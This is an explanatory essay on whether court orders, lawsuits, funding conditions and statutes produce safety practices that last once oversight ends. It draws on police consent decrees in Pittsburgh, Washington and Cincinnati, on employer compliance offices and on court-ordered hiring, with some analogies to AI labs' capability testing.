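# Do external mandates produce lasting safety practices inside AI organisations?

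## What counts as an external mandate, and what counts as a lasting safety practice?

An external mandate is a demand from outside an organisation that it adopt a practice, backed by a court, a law, a lawsuit or money. American judges have used court orders to desegregate school districts, remedy abuse in prisons and protect patients in state mental hospitals. Since the 1990s the federal government has used similar orders to reform police departments. AI organisations are newer targets. They include both public agencies that use AI systems and AI labs, the companies that train frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose ones).

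A safety practice is something an organisation does regularly to prevent harm, such as testing new AI models for dangerous capabilities before release. Staff or outside testers check whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The lab sets a threshold in advance, often in its frontier safety framework, a published document that describes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. If the model crosses the threshold, the lab delays the release until it has added safeguards. The lab gives up little by following this practice while results are mild, but much more when a result means delaying a product.

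### Kinds of mandate

Mandates differ in who can impose them, what the organisation stands to lose and when the pressure stops.

| Mandate | Who can impose it | What it threatens | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order or consent decree | A judge, usually after a suit by a government or a private group | Contempt of court, fines, in extreme cases loss of control over the organisation | When the judge finds sufficient compliance |
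| Damages lawsuit | A person or group claiming harm, through a court | Payments, legal costs, exposure of internal documents | At judgment or settlement, though someone else may sue |
| Conditional funding | A government, foundation or customer | Loss of a grant, payment or contract | When the money runs out or the funder drops the condition |
| Statute or regulator's order | A legislature, or an agency with legal powers | Fines, loss of a licence, a suit by the state | On repeal or withdrawal, or in practice when enforcement stops |

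A consent decree is a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. It usually lists reforms and a way of checking them. The police decrees rest on section 12601 of title 34 of the U.S. Code (2017), which prohibits a "pattern or practice" of police conduct that deprives people of their rights and allows the Attorney General to sue for an order ending it. *Monitoring Law Enforcement Consent Decrees* (Barge, Friedman and McGough) describes the usual course of a case. Justice Department staff interview officers, ride along on patrol and read internal reports. If they find an unlawful pattern, they publish their findings, and the city usually negotiates a list of changes. A federal judge then makes the agreement a court order and usually appoints a monitor, an independent person or team who reports on whether the department is complying.

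If a city keeps failing to meet the decree's terms, the judge can hold it in contempt and fine it for each day of non-compliance. In extreme cases, the judge can hand control of the department to someone else, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Everything You Need to Know about Consent Decrees*.

Oversight ends when a police department reaches "substantial compliance". *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (Chanin, 2015) gives the usual standard in the early police settlements as 95% compliance, held for two years. In Pittsburgh, the monitor checked 55 completed misconduct cases and found that 15 fell short, a failure rate of 27% against the 5% allowed. *The Justice Department's Pattern-or-Practice Police Reform Program, 1994–2017* (Walker, 2021) reports that decrees nominally run for five years, but many have run longer because the department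 had not complied by then. Walker counts 40 agencies that settled from 1994 to 2017. Of these, 20 had consent decrees and 20 signed memoranda of agreement, which generally involve a judge only if the government goes back to court.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming Patterns of Unconstitutional Policing*, individuals cannot sue under section 12601, though they can pursue other civil remedies. A plaintiff in a damages suit mainly seeks money, so the defendant can usually decide what to change, if anything. The payments can be large; Walker quotes a former Cincinnati police chief who put the cost of settling a number of lawsuits before the city's federal agreement at $10 million to $11 million.

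Conditional funding means grants, payments or contracts that go only to organisations that follow a stated practice. It requires no finding of wrongdoing. An organisation can avoid the condition by turning down the money, so the condition's force depends on how badly the organisation needs the funding. Officials may check recipients through a compliance review, in which they inspect an organisation's procedures and request changes.

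A statute has no natural end date, but the pressure behind it can disappear while it remains in force, as happened with the police statute. Walker describes how the Justice Department under George W. Bush brought no new consent decrees and relied on technical assistance letters, which recommended reforms but which no court could enforce. The Trump administration suspended the programme altogether in 2017.

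Such letters don't count as mandates, because a city faces no consequences for ignoring one. Miami and Cleveland each received one in the early 2000s. Abuse in both departments later grew substantially worse, although Walker allows that the first investigators may have missed it, and the Justice Department returned to obtain enforceable agreements. Walker takes this as a strong sign that troubled departments may need coercion. Two cases are weak evidence for that, particularly if the earlier investigations were poor.

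### Paper, practice and outcome

A mandate can succeed at three levels. An organisation may adopt a practice on paper, its staff may carry it out, and the people the mandate was meant to protect may end up better off. Barge and colleagues use the New Orleans police decree as an illustration. It required new policies on the use of force, an investigation of every use of force, and a board to review certain types of incident. Such a decree succeeds on paper when the department adopts the written policies, in practice when the board meets, reads the files and can send a bad investigation back, and in its outcome when officers hurt fewer people without justification.

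Paper compliance means having the required policy, office or report without the conduct it was meant to produce. The Justice Department's findings on the Cleveland police, which Walker summarises, give an example. Supervisors were supposed to investigate their officers' use of force, but some of their reports seemed designed from the outset to justify the officer. In almost every instance, commanders at each level approved inadequate reports without comment, so someone who checked only for signatures would have concluded that the review system worked.

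At an AI lab, the written framework promises a test. The practice exists if staff run the test on every relevant model, with enough time and access to do it properly, and if someone with authority will hold a release because of the result. Whether the practice leads to better outcomes is a separate question. A lab might run its test faithfully and still miss a dangerous capability because the test was poor. It might also avoid harm for reasons unrelated to the testing.

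Overseers differ in whether they assess process or outcomes. Chanin says police monitors assess process almost entirely, and recommends that they also set and report on goals for outcomes. Barge and colleagues describe a more demanding standard, "full and effective" compliance, which requires a department to show with data that it has dealt with the original unlawful pattern. An organisation assessed only on process can leave oversight with every procedure in order and no evidence that the procedures reduced harm.

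### What it means for a practice to last

Institutionalisation is the process by which a reform becomes part of an organisation's normal work. Chanin, using a definition from organisational research, describes its end point as an activity that continues over long periods "without continuing justification", meaning that nobody has to keep arguing for it. *Making Police Reforms Endure*, a guide from the US Justice Department's COPS Office, acknowledges that no established framework exists for institutionalising police reform.

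A safety practice counts as lasting if it meets three tests: the pressure that produced it has ended or weakened, staff still carry it out, and it can still affect decisions. The third test is needed because people can perform an empty routine for years.

The practice has to survive the end of oversight. This is the most obvious test and the one that researchers can most easily date.

A lasting practice also has to survive a change of leadership. A committed chief can keep a reform going by personal effort, and outsiders may mistake that effort for an institutional change. The first follow-up study in Pittsburgh gathered its evidence within about eighteen months of the decree's end, while the chief who had carried out the reforms was still in office, so it could not show what a successor would do.

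Finally, a practice counts as lasting only if the lab has kept to it when doing so put the lab at a disadvantage. Suppose a lab has tested ten models and none came near the threshold. An outsider can tell from the record that staff run the test, but not whether the lab would hold back an eleventh model that crossed the threshold a week before a competitor's launch. Until such a case arises, the outsider can only say that the practice has not failed.

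Researchers disagree about how long to wait before judging whether a practice has lasted. Chanin cites one view that assessment can begin after a year, and another that institutionalisation takes five to ten years to appear. Walker considers Chanin's own favourable verdict on Cincinnati premature, although Chanin reached it six years after federal oversight ended.

On what to look at, Chanin draws four measures from earlier research:

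- whether staff know the new rules and follow them;
- whether staff culture reflects the values behind the reform;
- how outcomes such as complaints, uses of force and lawsuits move over time;
- whether the organisation avoids major failures.

Staff knowledge and compliance are the most direct measures of the practice itself, but measuring them requires surveys or audits, and the organisation has to give the researcher access. Culture is harder to assess, though studies of policing have consistently found that changes in officers' norms and values predict whether a reform lasts. Nearly everyone Chanin interviewed thought outcome trends were the most useful guide.

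Major failures, such as a notorious beating or a corruption scandal, can undo public trust in a week. They are also rare, so their absence is weak evidence. An organisation with a 10% chance of a major failure each year still has a 59% chance of going five years without one (0.9⁵). Chanin relied on outcome trends and major failures, so his study is more direct evidence of results than of whether officers still followed the procedures.

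Once external pressure ends, a practice can follow one of three paths. For example, a hypothetical police department is ordered to review every use of force. Before the order, supervisors properly reviewed 40% of incidents. Under oversight, that share rose by 10 percentage points a year, reaching 80% in the fourth and final year.

| Path after oversight | Before the order | Last year of oversight | Four years later |
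|---|---|---|---|
| Gains hold | 40 | 80 | 95 |
| Gains stop growing | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Gains reverse | 40 | 80 | 50 |

Gains hold if a practice that was still improving when the pressure ended keeps improving, or if one that had already reached a high level stays there. Gains stop growing if improvement stops when the pressure ends. A researcher who compared only the first and last columns would record that case as a rise of 40 and miss that improvement had stopped when the judge left. Reversal can be partial. A department that slips from 80 to 50 has lost three-quarters of its gain but is still doing better than before the order, so one observer can fairly call the mandate a success and another a failure.

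### Why cause is hard to establish

Even a clear path does not show that the mandate produced it. *Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) is the classic treatment of this problem, and its main example is a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Traffic deaths there reached a record 324 in 1955. The governor ordered severe punishment for speeding, deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and he announced that the programme had saved 40 lives.

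Campbell's objection begins with the timing. Governments tend to act after an exceptionally bad year, and an exceptionally bad year is usually followed by a less bad one whatever anybody does. This is regression to the mean. In a simple model, the expected figure for next year is

*expected next year = average + r × (this year − average)*

where *r* is the correlation between one year and the next. Suppose, for illustration, that Connecticut's long-run average was 280 and *r* was 0.5. After a year of 324 deaths, the expected figure would be 280 + 0.5 × 44 = 302 with no crackdown at all, and chance would account for 22 of the 40 lives. Campbell had too few years of data to work out the real correction with any confidence. He did offer some dry advice to administrators who need a good result whether or not it is valid: pick the very worst year and the very worst place.

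Outside pressure tends to fall on organisations that are doing badly, so some improvement is likely in any case. The Justice Department, for example, investigated 69 of the more than 15,000 US police agencies between 1994 and 2017, and it chose departments with serious problems. Conversely, if a judge releases a department from a consent decree after two unusually good years, its figures will probably slip a little even if nobody has relaxed, and a researcher could mistake the slip for an erosion of safety practices.

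Reforms also change what people write down. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, reported thefts of under $50 rose sharply. Wilson had predicted this because he was also reforming the record-keeping. Recorded homicides, which are harder to leave unrecorded, barely changed. For this reason, Campbell recommends using several measures with different weaknesses.

The police decrees have the same difficulty. A department that starts taking complaints by telephone and email may receive more of them even if its officers are behaving better. Between 1998 and 2005 the Washington police changed how they defined and categorised uses of force, which made a consistent comparison nearly impossible. At an AI lab, a new duty to report safety incidents could likewise raise the number recorded without any change in how often they happen.

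The scandal that led to a mandate may also cause change on its own. Cincinnati's 2002 agreement followed a police shooting and riots the year before, which gave the city reasons to change its police with or without federal lawyers. Campbell saw the same possibility in Connecticut, where public alarm at the 1955 death toll may have made people drive more carefully. Unrelated events can also affect the results. In Connecticut, 1956 might have been a dry year, or more drivers might have bought seat belts.

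The best remedy short of a randomised experiment is to compare similar places that had no mandate. Campbell compared Connecticut with four other states. Deaths also fell in those states in 1956, which suggests that weather or safer cars had played some part. But over the next three years Connecticut's death rate fell faster than theirs, and he concluded that the crackdown had some effect.

Research on police decrees has seldom had data that good. Of the 24 jurisdictions that came under federal oversight between 1994 and 2008, 11 had reached substantial compliance when Chanin did his study, and only three of those were willing or able to give him outcome data. Even for these three, figures from before the reform were often missing. Cincinnati's complaints authority, for example, began collecting data in 2005, three years after federal reform started. Chanin therefore draws no causal conclusions,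 and nobody knows whether the eight departments that gave him no data would have looked better or worse.

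## Why might a practice outlast the pressure that produced it?

When a judge closes a case or inspectors stop visiting, an organisation loses its original reason for following a practice. Researchers have described five mechanisms that can affect whether staff continue it: deterrence, changed routines, internal advocates, decoupling and resentment. These imply different outcomes after the pressure ends, although several can operate in the same organisation at once.

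### Penalties, costs and routines

Deterrence means that an organisation follows a practice because it expects to lose more by refusing. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, so a 30% chance each year of a fine of 30 gives an expected penalty of 9 a year. If nothing else supports the practice, it will last only while a penalty remains likely. *The Strength of a Weak State* (Dobbin and Sutton, 1998) attributes this view to students of law and regulation, who expect employers' compliance efforts to be proportional to the threat of sanctions.

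An illustration with invented figures shows how this works. A court orders an organisation to follow a safety practice for five years. Setting it up costs 20, mostly for training and software, and running it costs 10 a year. The practice also brings the organisation a benefit of 6 a year, perhaps because it has fewer accidents. The expected penalty for refusing is 9 a year. Over the five years, adoption is worth

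5 × (6 + 9 − 10) = 25

which is more than the set-up cost of 20, so the organisation complies. When the order ends, the penalty disappears. Another year of the practice would cost 10 and bring in 6, so the organisation drops it. The 20 it spent at the start makes no difference, because it can't recover that money by continuing.

The set-up cost does mean that starting a practice takes a stronger threat than continuing it. Adoption was worthwhile only if the expected penalty was more than 8 a year, since 5 × (6 + 8 − 10) is exactly 20, whereas continuing is worthwhile with any penalty over 4. Occasional inspections or the chance of another lawsuit can therefore keep a practice going even if they would have been too weak to start it. An observer could easily conclude that the practice had outlasted the pressure when a smaller threat was still supporting it.

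Changed routines can keep a practice going without any threat. Over five years, staff learn to do the work faster, stop needing consultants and design other procedures around it. Suppose that by the end of the order the running cost has fallen from 10 to 5 a year. The benefit of 6 now exceeds the cost, so the organisation keeps the practice. It would not have adopted the practice voluntarily, because it would have lost 20 on the set-up and 4 a year for five years while staff were learning, a total of 40. At a gain of 1 a year, it would then have needed another 40 years to break even.

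Dobbin and Sutton describe a case from the textile industry that may have worked this way. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the permitted level of airborne cotton dust to prevent brown lung disease. The industry fought the rule and lost in the Supreme Court. Meanwhile, managers at one company automated their cotton production to reduce workers' exposure, and they won over the company's executives by documenting gains in productivity. A company in that position would have little reason to bring back its old machines if the government repealed the rule. But the managers who reported the gains were also trying to win support for the change, and most safety practices don't make production more efficient.

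Routines also wear out. If the organisation in the illustration has to replace its software at a cost of 20, a gain of 1 a year will not cover that. The people who learned to run the practice cheaply may also leave. A practice that survives only because it has become cheap could continue for several years and then disappear in a reorganisation, long after a researcher has recorded it as a success.

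Competition can change the result again. Suppose the same court order covered the organisation's rivals, and they drop the practice as soon as the order ends. If keeping the practice now costs the organisation 3 a year in lost business, the annual result is 6 − 5 − 3 = −2, and it drops the practice too, despite what its staff have learned. If the order had never covered the rivals, the organisation would have lost that business from the start. Adoption would then have been worth only 5 × (6 + 9 − 10 − 3) = 10, half the set-up cost, and the organisation would have done better to refuse and risk the penalty. Competition matters more for AI labs, which race to release models, than for police departments.

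An organisation can also escape a mandate by giving up the activity it covers. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 imposed complex rules on American employers that offered pensions, but did not require them to offer any. According to Dobbin and Sutton, thousands of small companies abandoned their pension plans to avoid the cost of complying.

### Staff with a stake in the practice

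In the illustration so far, the organisation is a single decision-maker that knows what the practice is worth. In a real organisation, someone has to estimate the benefit of 6 a year. After a few years under a mandate, that person is often a specialist whose job the mandate created.

Dobbin and Sutton studied how this happened at 279 American employers. In the early 1970s Congress and federal agencies strengthened the law on job discrimination, workplace safety and employee benefits. The rules were complicated, kept changing and were vague about how to comply. Discrimination suits under the Civil Rights Act rose from several hundred a year in the early 1970s to more than 5,000 by the end of the decade. Employers responded by hiring experts and giving them departments, although no law required this. Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s the share of employers with a health and safety office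 doubled to over 30%, and 40% acquired an equal employment office.

The specialists then changed their case for these offices. In 1975 writers in management journals recommended the offices as a way to comply with the law. By 1985 writers in the same journals argued that the offices helped companies manage staff efficiently. Safety specialists, for instance, told executives that a safe workplace would win employees' loyalty and that one serious accident could undo years of good publicity.

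In the early 1980s the Reagan administration cut enforcement in all three areas, but employers went on creating the offices. A simple deterrence account would have predicted that they would lose interest. *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* (Kelly and Dobbin, 1998) follows the anti-discrimination programmes and credits their survival to the specialists employers had hired to run them.

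This evidence counts against deterrence more than it first appears to. Employees could still sue after the cuts, and a weakened threat can be enough to preserve an existing practice. But employers were also opening new offices, and a weakened threat is much less likely to persuade an employer to pay for one. The growth in numbers doesn't directly show how many older offices survived, though, because an employer that opened its first safety office in 1983 was not keeping up an old practice. An office's existence also doesn't show that its staff could stop a dangerous machine.

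In the illustration, specialists would save the practice if they convinced executives that it was worth 11 a year instead of 6, even if it still cost 10. They might have discovered a real benefit that nobody had noticed before the mandate. They might also be protecting their jobs; Dobbin and Sutton note that professionals exaggerated the risk of litigation to win resources. Either way, the practice now depends on their influence, and a new chief executive who doesn't believe them, or who merges their department into another, could end it even if its costs and benefits stayed the same.

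### Adopting the form without changing the work

Employers may also have opened these offices because other employers had them. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) identified three kinds of pressure that make organisations in the same field become alike. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need to appear legitimate. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy one another when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members bring similar ideas about good practice wherever they work.

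Organisations can face coercive pressure without a direct order. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* describes how DiMaggio and Powell watched consultants at WNET, a New York public television station that relied on government money. After the Reagan administration cut that funding, the station was under pressure to conform so that it wouldn't upset its critics in Washington.

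If DiMaggio and Powell are right, a practice that began under a mandate can last because rivals have adopted it and professionals have come to expect it. But organisations can copy a department or a written policy much more easily than the work it is supposed to produce.

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, policies and programmes, can differ from what its staff do each day. Courts, funders and the public expect certain structures, and an organisation without them looks negligent. But the structures may interfere with the work, or different outsiders may make conflicting demands. An organisation that tried to enforce every structure strictly would expose these conflicts and lose support.

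Meyer and Rowan call the usual solution decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the structure that outsiders expect while its work continues much as before. Managers leave decisions to professionals and don't check them closely. They state goals vaguely, avoid collecting data on results and turn inspections into ceremonies. A company can put up No Smoking signs and open a safety department to protect itself against charges of negligence, whether or not anybody enforces the rules. It can also commission economic forecasts that nobody reads and, after a failure, use them as evidence that its managers were prudent.

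Decoupling can be far cheaper than real adoption. Suppose the organisation in the illustration could set up a paper version of its safety practice for 2 and run it for 1 a year. If inspectors couldn't tell the difference, the paper version would remove the same expected penalty of 9 a year. Over five years it would be worth 5 × (9 − 1) − 2 = 38, compared with 25 − 20 = 5 for the real practice. The paper version is also more likely to survive the end of the order, because it only has to be worth more than 1 a year to the organisation. Reassuring an insurer or customer might be enough.

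Better inspection would remove much of this advantage, but Meyer and Rowan argue that outsiders often prefer not to inspect. Accrediting bodies, boards of trustees and government agencies tend to accept an organisation's credentials at face value because this is more stable than constant checking. The Cleveland police commanders who approved inadequate reports without comment did something similar inside one department.

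Meyer and Rowan do not regard decoupling as fraud. They point out that staff who believe in the official structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and they take no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. Their paper and DiMaggio and Powell's are works of theory that propose hypotheses for others to test. Both give good reasons to check whether organisations carry out their official practices, but neither provides evidence of how often they fail to.

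### Resentment of an imposed practice

People who feel forced into a practice may put less effort into it than people who chose it. DiMento and Hestermann (1993), in *Ordering the Elephants to Dance*, found this in a dispute over the Century Freeway, a 17-mile road through southern Los Angeles County. Residents and campaign groups sued to block it in 1972. A 1979 consent decree between the parties let construction proceed but required the state to replace housing lost to the road and meet targets for hiring women and minorities. After amendments in 1981, the housing target was 3,700 units, of which the state had built 32 by May 1983.

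DiMento and Hestermann interviewed 125 people who had worked on the decree, including lawyers, engineers and administrators. Many staff at Caltrans, the state's highway agency, saw the decree as an "imposed agreement". Senior officials in the governor's administration had largely agreed with the plaintiffs and accepted nearly all their demands, while the engineers and administrators who had to carry out the terms had little say. Caltrans officials said this led to delay, internal conflict and selective compliance. Some interviewees believed that people in the transport agencies wanted the housing programme to fail so that it wouldn't set a precedent. One said staff got no clear message that getting things done on the project would help their careers.

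The housing programme had other problems besides resentment. The decree gave it to a separate state agency, which went through four directors in a short time and left more than 30% of the programme's positions vacant. Federal officials also held the housing to rules they had written for roads. A management review mostly blamed the Caltrans director, who had told some of his staff to "stay out" of the programme as far as possible. But construction remained slow even after Caltrans became heavily involved in 1983. Most Caltrans interviewees had initially approved of including housing in the decree, but fewer than a third approved of putting the other agency in charge. They seem to have resented losing control more than they resented the goal.

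The study covers the years when the decree was in force, so it can't show what resentful staff do after court oversight ends. But DiMento and Hestermann cite earlier research which found that even officials who consider a policy illegitimate change their behaviour when severe sanctions are likely. A practice that staff resent could therefore look much like one they accept until the oversight ends. If staff in the illustration then did only the minimum and the annual benefit fell from 6 to 4, the organisation would drop the practice even after learning had cut its cost to 5.

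Involving the people affected in writing the terms, as DiMento and Hestermann recommend, can reduce resentment. This is supposed to be an advantage of consent decrees over orders written by a judge. The freeway case suggests that the advantage depends on who takes part, because officials can voluntarily sign a settlement that other people are then forced to carry out.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

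Checking a practice once after the pressure ends will rarely show why it lasted or stopped. It may continue because it takes little money or effort, because influential specialists keep it going, or because some of the threat remains. It may stop because staff resented it or because they had no further reason to continue. More specific observations would help distinguish these explanations.

| Mechanism | Observation that would point to it |
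|---|---|
| Deterrence | Staff do more when a penalty becomes more likely and less when it becomes less likely, even while the mandate is in force |
| Changed routines | Staff continue with no threat and no specialists to defend the practice, but stop when it needs a large new investment |
| Internal advocates | The practice weakens after the specialists leave or lose influence, although its costs are the same |
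| Decoupling | The office and the paperwork remain, but decisions were no different even when the pressure was strongest |
| Resentment | The practice declines more where staff had no say in the terms than in similar organisations where they did |

Resentment and deterrence can also lead to different outcomes after a mandate ends. In the earlier police example, supervisors properly reviewed 40% of uses of force before the order and 80% by its final year. If only the threat of a penalty had changed their behaviour, the rate should fall back to about 40% after the judge leaves. If the order also made supervisors resentful, the rate could fall below 40%, because some who used to review incidents carefully by choice might now do so only when forced.

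## Do reforms ordered by courts survive when the court leaves?

The best evidence comes from police departments, with some from schools and prisons, and it is mixed. Court orders to hire more Black police officers produced gains that lasted at least fifteen years. Practices that depend on supervisors' daily effort, such as investigating uses of force, have held up less well. In Washington they began to weaken in the year the monitor left.

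### From investigation to release

A small office in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division runs the police programme. Walker writes that it receives hundreds of requests for investigations and makes confidential inquiries into a few departments. It favours cases involving a common problem, such as excessive force, or an emerging one, such as the treatment of people in mental health crises. Cities rarely fight the findings of a full investigation. Only three places had challenged the department in court by 2017, and two of them won. Most cities seem to have decided that a trial would be expensive, would publicise their officers' misconduct and might end in defeat.

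A department that leaves oversight loses its monitor's expert advice as well as its inspections. Besides measuring compliance, monitors help departments write policies, settle arguments over whether a reform satisfies the decree, and publicly criticise slow progress. In Albuquerque, the monitoring team spent one entire reporting period giving technical help.

Police departments can also leave oversight before they fully comply, because the Justice Department allows for technical breaches and temporary failures. In Washington the monitor recommended ending oversight in 2008 even though the police had not reached substantial compliance on every provision. Officers were completing 86% to 91% of the required use-of-force reports. The monitor called this rate quite high, although it was below the usual 95% standard.

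### Pittsburgh before and after its chief left

Pittsburgh signed the first police decree in April 1997, and the court lifted most of it in September 2002. *Can Federal Intervention Bring Lasting Improvement in Local Policing?* (Davis, Henderson and Ortiz, 2005), a Vera Institute study, examines what happened next. Between March 2003 and March 2004, the researchers interviewed commanders, attended meetings, surveyed more than 100 officers and commissioned a telephone survey of 400 residents.

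The researchers found the main reforms still in use. The decree had required an early-warning system, a database that identifies officers whose records suggest a problem. The system had to cover 14 categories, including complaints, uses of force and traffic stops. The police had added four more and were planning others. For some categories, the software compared each officer with colleagues in similar jobs. Every quarter, commanders had to explain the results to the chief, Robert McNeilly. At the meeting the researchers attended, he questioned commanders about individual officers and warned them about making too few field checks.

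An internal police unit had also taken over the monitor's quarterly inspections, using the same methods. Officers still received yearly training in ethics, cultural diversity and calming confrontations, although the city could no longer afford outside instructors for much of it. All this continued through a budget crisis in which the force shrank from 1,175 officers to 915 before the city rehired most of those it had laid off.

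This is good evidence because Davis and colleagues looked at the practices themselves. But McNeilly, a strong supporter of the decree, was still chief, so they tested only whether the reforms survived the monitor's departure. Many officers resented the reforms. A majority said the reforms had increased accountability, but very few thought they had improved the department's performance.

Chanin followed the city for longer and found that policing worsened after the decree ended. Residents made an average of 556 allegations of misconduct a year under the decree and 822 a year in the six years after it, a rise of 48%. Meanwhile, the department disciplined fewer officers. Officers used force 1,033 times a year from 2003 to 2005, McNeilly's last three years, and 1,427 times a year from 2006 to 2012. Crime was falling throughout, so rising crime can't explain the increase.

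McNeilly left in January 2006, after the city elected a mayor he had long been in conflict with. He offered to stay for a while to help his successor and asked to discuss the decree, but the new mayor never took him up on it. The city leaders who followed showed little interest in outside scrutiny. After residents complained about the policing of protests at the 2009 G-20 summit, the mayor's office went to court to keep police documents from the city's independent review board. The mayor then replaced five of the board's seven members. By 2014 another mayor was warning that the police were "on the verge of another consent decree".

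The two studies are compatible, since one covers the first year or so under the same chief and the other mostly covers later years. I think the reforms' dependence on McNeilly is probably part of the explanation, but complaints had been rising since 1998, and three of the six years in the higher average fell under him. Assaults on officers also rose, from 280 a year under the decree to 353 a year after 2003. Officers who face more violence may lawfully use more force, although more aggressive policing could also have caused both increases.

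Because Chanin studied outcomes, his results can't show whether commanders had stopped using the early-warning system or were still using it with less effect.

### Washington and Cincinnati

Washington's record is harder to interpret. Its police were under a federal agreement from June 2001 to June 2008. Allegations of misconduct averaged 563 a year from 2001 to 2007, then rose to 1,063 in 2008 and 1,259 in 2009. The agreement had made it easier to complain, but Chanin doubts that this explains a sudden jump so many years later. More than 90 officers were arrested between 2009 and 2012. But recorded uses of force fell sharply in 2008 and 2009, and the city's payouts in lawsuits over force kept falling, apart from those arising from mass protests.

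The Office of the D.C. Auditor's *The Durability of Police Reform* (2016) found that, seven years after oversight ended, the city's police department still had policies on force that largely followed the agreement. It found no sign that excessive force had again become a problem. But in 2008 the department had begun to narrow the types of force that officers had to report. It had also reorganised its specialist investigation team, and the quality of investigations had declined.

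The fall in recorded force is less reassuring because officers no longer had to record some incidents. Shootings are much harder to leave out of the records. Officers intentionally fired their guns 31 times in 2007, seven times in 2010 and 15 times in 2015. This is better evidence of an improvement, but it isn't clear that federal oversight caused it. There were 28 such shootings in 2001 and 30 in 2004, so the number hardly changed while the monitor was there.

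The reviewers were also assessing their own work. Michael Bromwich, who led the review, had been the monitor, and in 2008 he had described the reforms as a model for other cities. That gave him a reason to find that they had lasted, though he also reported serious failures. The police agreed to carry out 15 of his team's 38 recommendations in full and 13 in part. Nine years later, the Office of the D.C. Auditor's *MPD Implements Policies on Use of Force Investigations; Use in Practice Uncertain* (2025) reported that the department had adopted new rules for investigating the use of force, but it was unclear whether staff consistently followed them.

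The most encouraging figures come from Cincinnati, where police use of force fell by 46% between 2002 and 2012 while crime was fairly stable. Federal oversight ended in 2007, and the improvement continued afterwards. The city's complaints authority investigated 56 allegations of excessive force in 2012, 36% fewer than in 2006. The fall in allegations is unlikely to mean that complaining had become harder, because people who once had to visit a police station could by then complain anonymously by telephone or email.

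Besides the federal agreement, the city signed a Collaborative Agreement with community groups and the police union, which committed the police to work with residents on the causes of crime. Walker describes how the chief and some commanders at first withheld data from the monitoring team and ordered one of its members out of police headquarters. In 2005 the monitor told the court that the department was in material breach, and the judge made the settlement enforceable by the court. According to Chanin, police use of force then fell by an average of 11% a year. The timing is consistent with the stronger threat of court enforcement having worked, but this is a single case.

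Success in Cincinnati may not have been permanent. City leaders and the police chief had abandoned the Collaborative Agreement by 2018, which is why Walker considers the favourable verdict premature. But he doesn't show that uses of force rose again, and officers could have kept their new habits after the formal partnership ended.

Chanin's study can't establish how often police reforms last, because it has data from only three of the 11 departments released from oversight and draws no causal conclusions. He later added Los Angeles, which improved, and Prince George's County, Maryland, where a major corruption scandal made the results difficult to interpret.

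### Court-ordered hiring

The strongest evidence that courts can produce lasting change comes from police hiring and promotion. Starting in the 1970s, many departments that lost or settled discrimination suits had to follow plans to hire and promote more Black officers. Alabama's state police, for example, had to hire or promote one Black candidate for every white candidate until the upper ranks were at least 25% Black.

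*Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?* (Miller and Segal, 2008) covers 479 of the largest American law enforcement agencies from 1973 to 2005. Miller and Segal found discrimination suits against 140 of them. Courts imposed hiring plans on 117, and 67 of those plans ended during the study period. The sample includes far more cases than any study of the Justice Department's decrees, as well as hundreds of departments that nobody had sued.

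Their main measure was the difference between the Black share of a department's staff and the Black share of the local population. A department with 10% Black staff in a city with 15% Black residents has a gap of −5 percentage points. The average gaps for full-time staff were:

| Departments | 1973 | 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sued | −5.0 | −2.9 | +2.1 |
| Hiring plan that ended by 2008 | −10.3 | −2.7 | +7.6 |
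| Hiring plan with no known end | −11.3 | −1.0 | +10.3 |

Departments that were never sued also improved, by 2.1 points, so a simple estimate of the courts' effect is 5.5 points rather than the full 7.6. This is a difference-in-differences estimate, meaning the change in one group minus the change in a comparison group. Miller and Segal made the comparison more carefully, following each department from year to year and allowing for permanent differences between departments.

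Miller and Segal estimate that the plans raised Black employment by 4.5 percentage points among full-time staff and 6.2 points in the higher ranks, and their 2012 journal version gives the same range. But these averages include plans still running in 2005. Where plans had ended, the gain by the end date was 2.3 points for full-time staff and 3.2 in the higher ranks, after an average of 14 years. The finding about persistence applies to these smaller gains.

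Over the next fifteen years, those departments did not lose ground compared with departments that had never been sued, but they stopped gaining. They fell behind departments whose plans continued by more than 4 points among full-time staff and more than 7 points in the higher ranks. Before the plans ended, these two groups had been improving at about the same rate, so ending the plans probably caused the slowdown.

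Regression to the mean seems unlikely to explain the rise in Black representation after departments were sued. Plaintiffs may have sued after an unusually bad period, when some recovery was likely anyway. But Black representation in the sued departments had been worsening relative to others for more than five years, and it turned sharply upwards when the suits began. Miller and Segal also allowed for recent changes in each department's figures, and this barely affected their results.

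The gains also did not erode in growing departments, which made up more than 60% of those whose plans had ended. This makes it less likely that departments returned to their old hiring habits but the effect was slow to appear. White officers were older on average and retired sooner, so a department that hired few Black officers might have kept the same proportion of them for years. In a growing department, new recruits change that proportion more quickly.

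After allowing for national trends, Miller and Segal found no lasting effect on women in the higher ranks. In departments whose plans ended, women's share of those ranks rose from 4.8% in 1973 to 34.1% in 2005, but it rose almost as much in departments that were never sued, from 4.7% to 33.1%.

The study is about the composition of the workforce and doesn't test whether officers treat the public better. The ordered practice may not have survived either, because a department could drop its hiring targets and still employ the people it had recruited under them.

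### Schools and prisons

School desegregation seems to have been less durable. American schools became much less segregated after *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against separate schools for Black and white children. Chanin cites several scholars, including Reardon, Grewal, Kalogrides and Greenberg (2012), who documented rising segregation in later decades. Some blame legal limits on how long federal judges could manage school districts.

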